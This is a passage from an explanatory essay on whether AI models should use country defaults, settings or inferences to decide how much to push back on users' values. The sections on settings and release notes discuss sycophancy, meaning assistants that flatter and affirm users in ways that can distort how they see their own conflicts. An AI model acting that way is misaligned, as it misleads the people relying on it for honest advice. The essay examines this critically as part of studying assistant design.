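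Country is more informative when a company worries mainly about extreme reactions. Under the same assumptions, if people more than 1.5 standard deviations below the world average found a moral comment intolerable, they would make up about 10.6% of the less accepting country and 2.8% of the more accepting one. Two countries that overlap heavily could therefore still produce very different numbers of furious complaints. A company that looked only at complaints might conclude that everyone in the less accepting country rejects pushback, even though nearly 90% of people there don't feel that strongly.

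All these figures measure acceptance with a single score, although people may accept pushback on some values and not on others. They also measure only whether a default suits the person using the assistant, and a default that suited every brother could still be unfair to his sister.

### Defaults, settings and guesses

One response to the statistical objection is to let users choose, but defenders of country defaults can reply that most users never will. In a 2019 review of 58 studies, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found that making an option the default substantially increases how often people end up with it, though the effect varied a lot. The designer Jared Spool reported in 2011 that, in an informal survey of several hundred Microsoft Word users, fewer than 5% had changed any of the program's settings. More people might change an assistant's behaviour than a word processor's settings,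 because they can just tell the assistant to stop lecturing them.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose a company starts with one worldwide default that suits half its users, and that everyone who changes the setting gets what they want. If 5% of users change it, 55% end up with a setting that suits them. Country defaults would suit 60% even if nobody changed them, and the worldwide default reaches that figure only if 10% of users change the setting. If Spool's 5% is roughly right for assistants, the choice of default matters more than the settings menu.

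Instead of setting a different default for each country, a company could ask every new user one question, such as "If a message you're writing might hurt someone, should I mention it?" People could then choose without having to find a menu. Many would probably tap the first answer, so the company would need to vary the order. Users may also find the idea more reasonable when asked about it in general than when they receive an actual comment.

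Some defaults already differ for reasons unrelated to culture. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering in October 2026 for signed-out users and those on its Free and Go plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. If fewer people pay for the more expensive plans in India than in the United States, the average user in each country may now get a different amount of flattery. A company that wants to treat countries equally would have to consider its prices as well as its rules.

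Settings can also entrench sycophancy. In the American experiments on wording, people generally preferred affirming assistants and would have had trouble noticing some of the effects on how they saw their own conflicts. A user who has just quarrelled with his sister may consent to switching off disagreement while he is angry, then never switch it back on. The company could ask again after a few months, or let users choose when the default returns. It could also offer separate settings for tone and substance, so that users who want a less harsh assistant don't have to accept a less honest one.

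But a company can misuse this argument by treating every request for less criticism as a sign of weakness, which makes its settings meaningless. A woman who has heard enough from her relatives about her choice to stay at home may have a good reason not to want the same discussion with a program. The worry about sycophancy is strongest when a setting affects other people or the user seems to be losing touch with reality, and weakest when the user has thought about an issue for years and just wants a letter written.

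The assistant could also avoid relying on settings by working out what each user would accept. The language of the conversation is a poor clue to this, as the Tamil speaker in Toronto shows. If the assistant assumed that anybody writing in Arabic wanted deference to fathers, it would fail an Egyptian woman who had turned to it because everyone around her defers to them. She might not know that an English speaker would have got a different reply.

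Such guesses could also conflict with OpenAI's rules on fairness. The 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant to apply the same standards in similar situations and not to show preference based on demographic details, unless the law or the context requires it. Its example is a mathematical proof that should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. An assistant that comments on a message from Michael but not on the same message from Mohan seems to break this rule. Culture is arguably relevant to family advice in a way that it isn't to a proof, but a first name is weak evidence of it. A company that relied on names would be stereotyping its users even if most of its guesses were right.

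What users write about themselves is better evidence. The October 2026 Model Spec includes guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to understand people's preferences, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI warns against generalising too far from them. If the brother has explained that he and his sister agreed years ago to take turns caring for their parents, the assistant has good reason not to question the duty, wherever he lives. If he hasn't, it can ask, "Have you two already talked about who will look after them?" He can answer that in a few seconds, and the question would be sensible in Chennai or Berlin.
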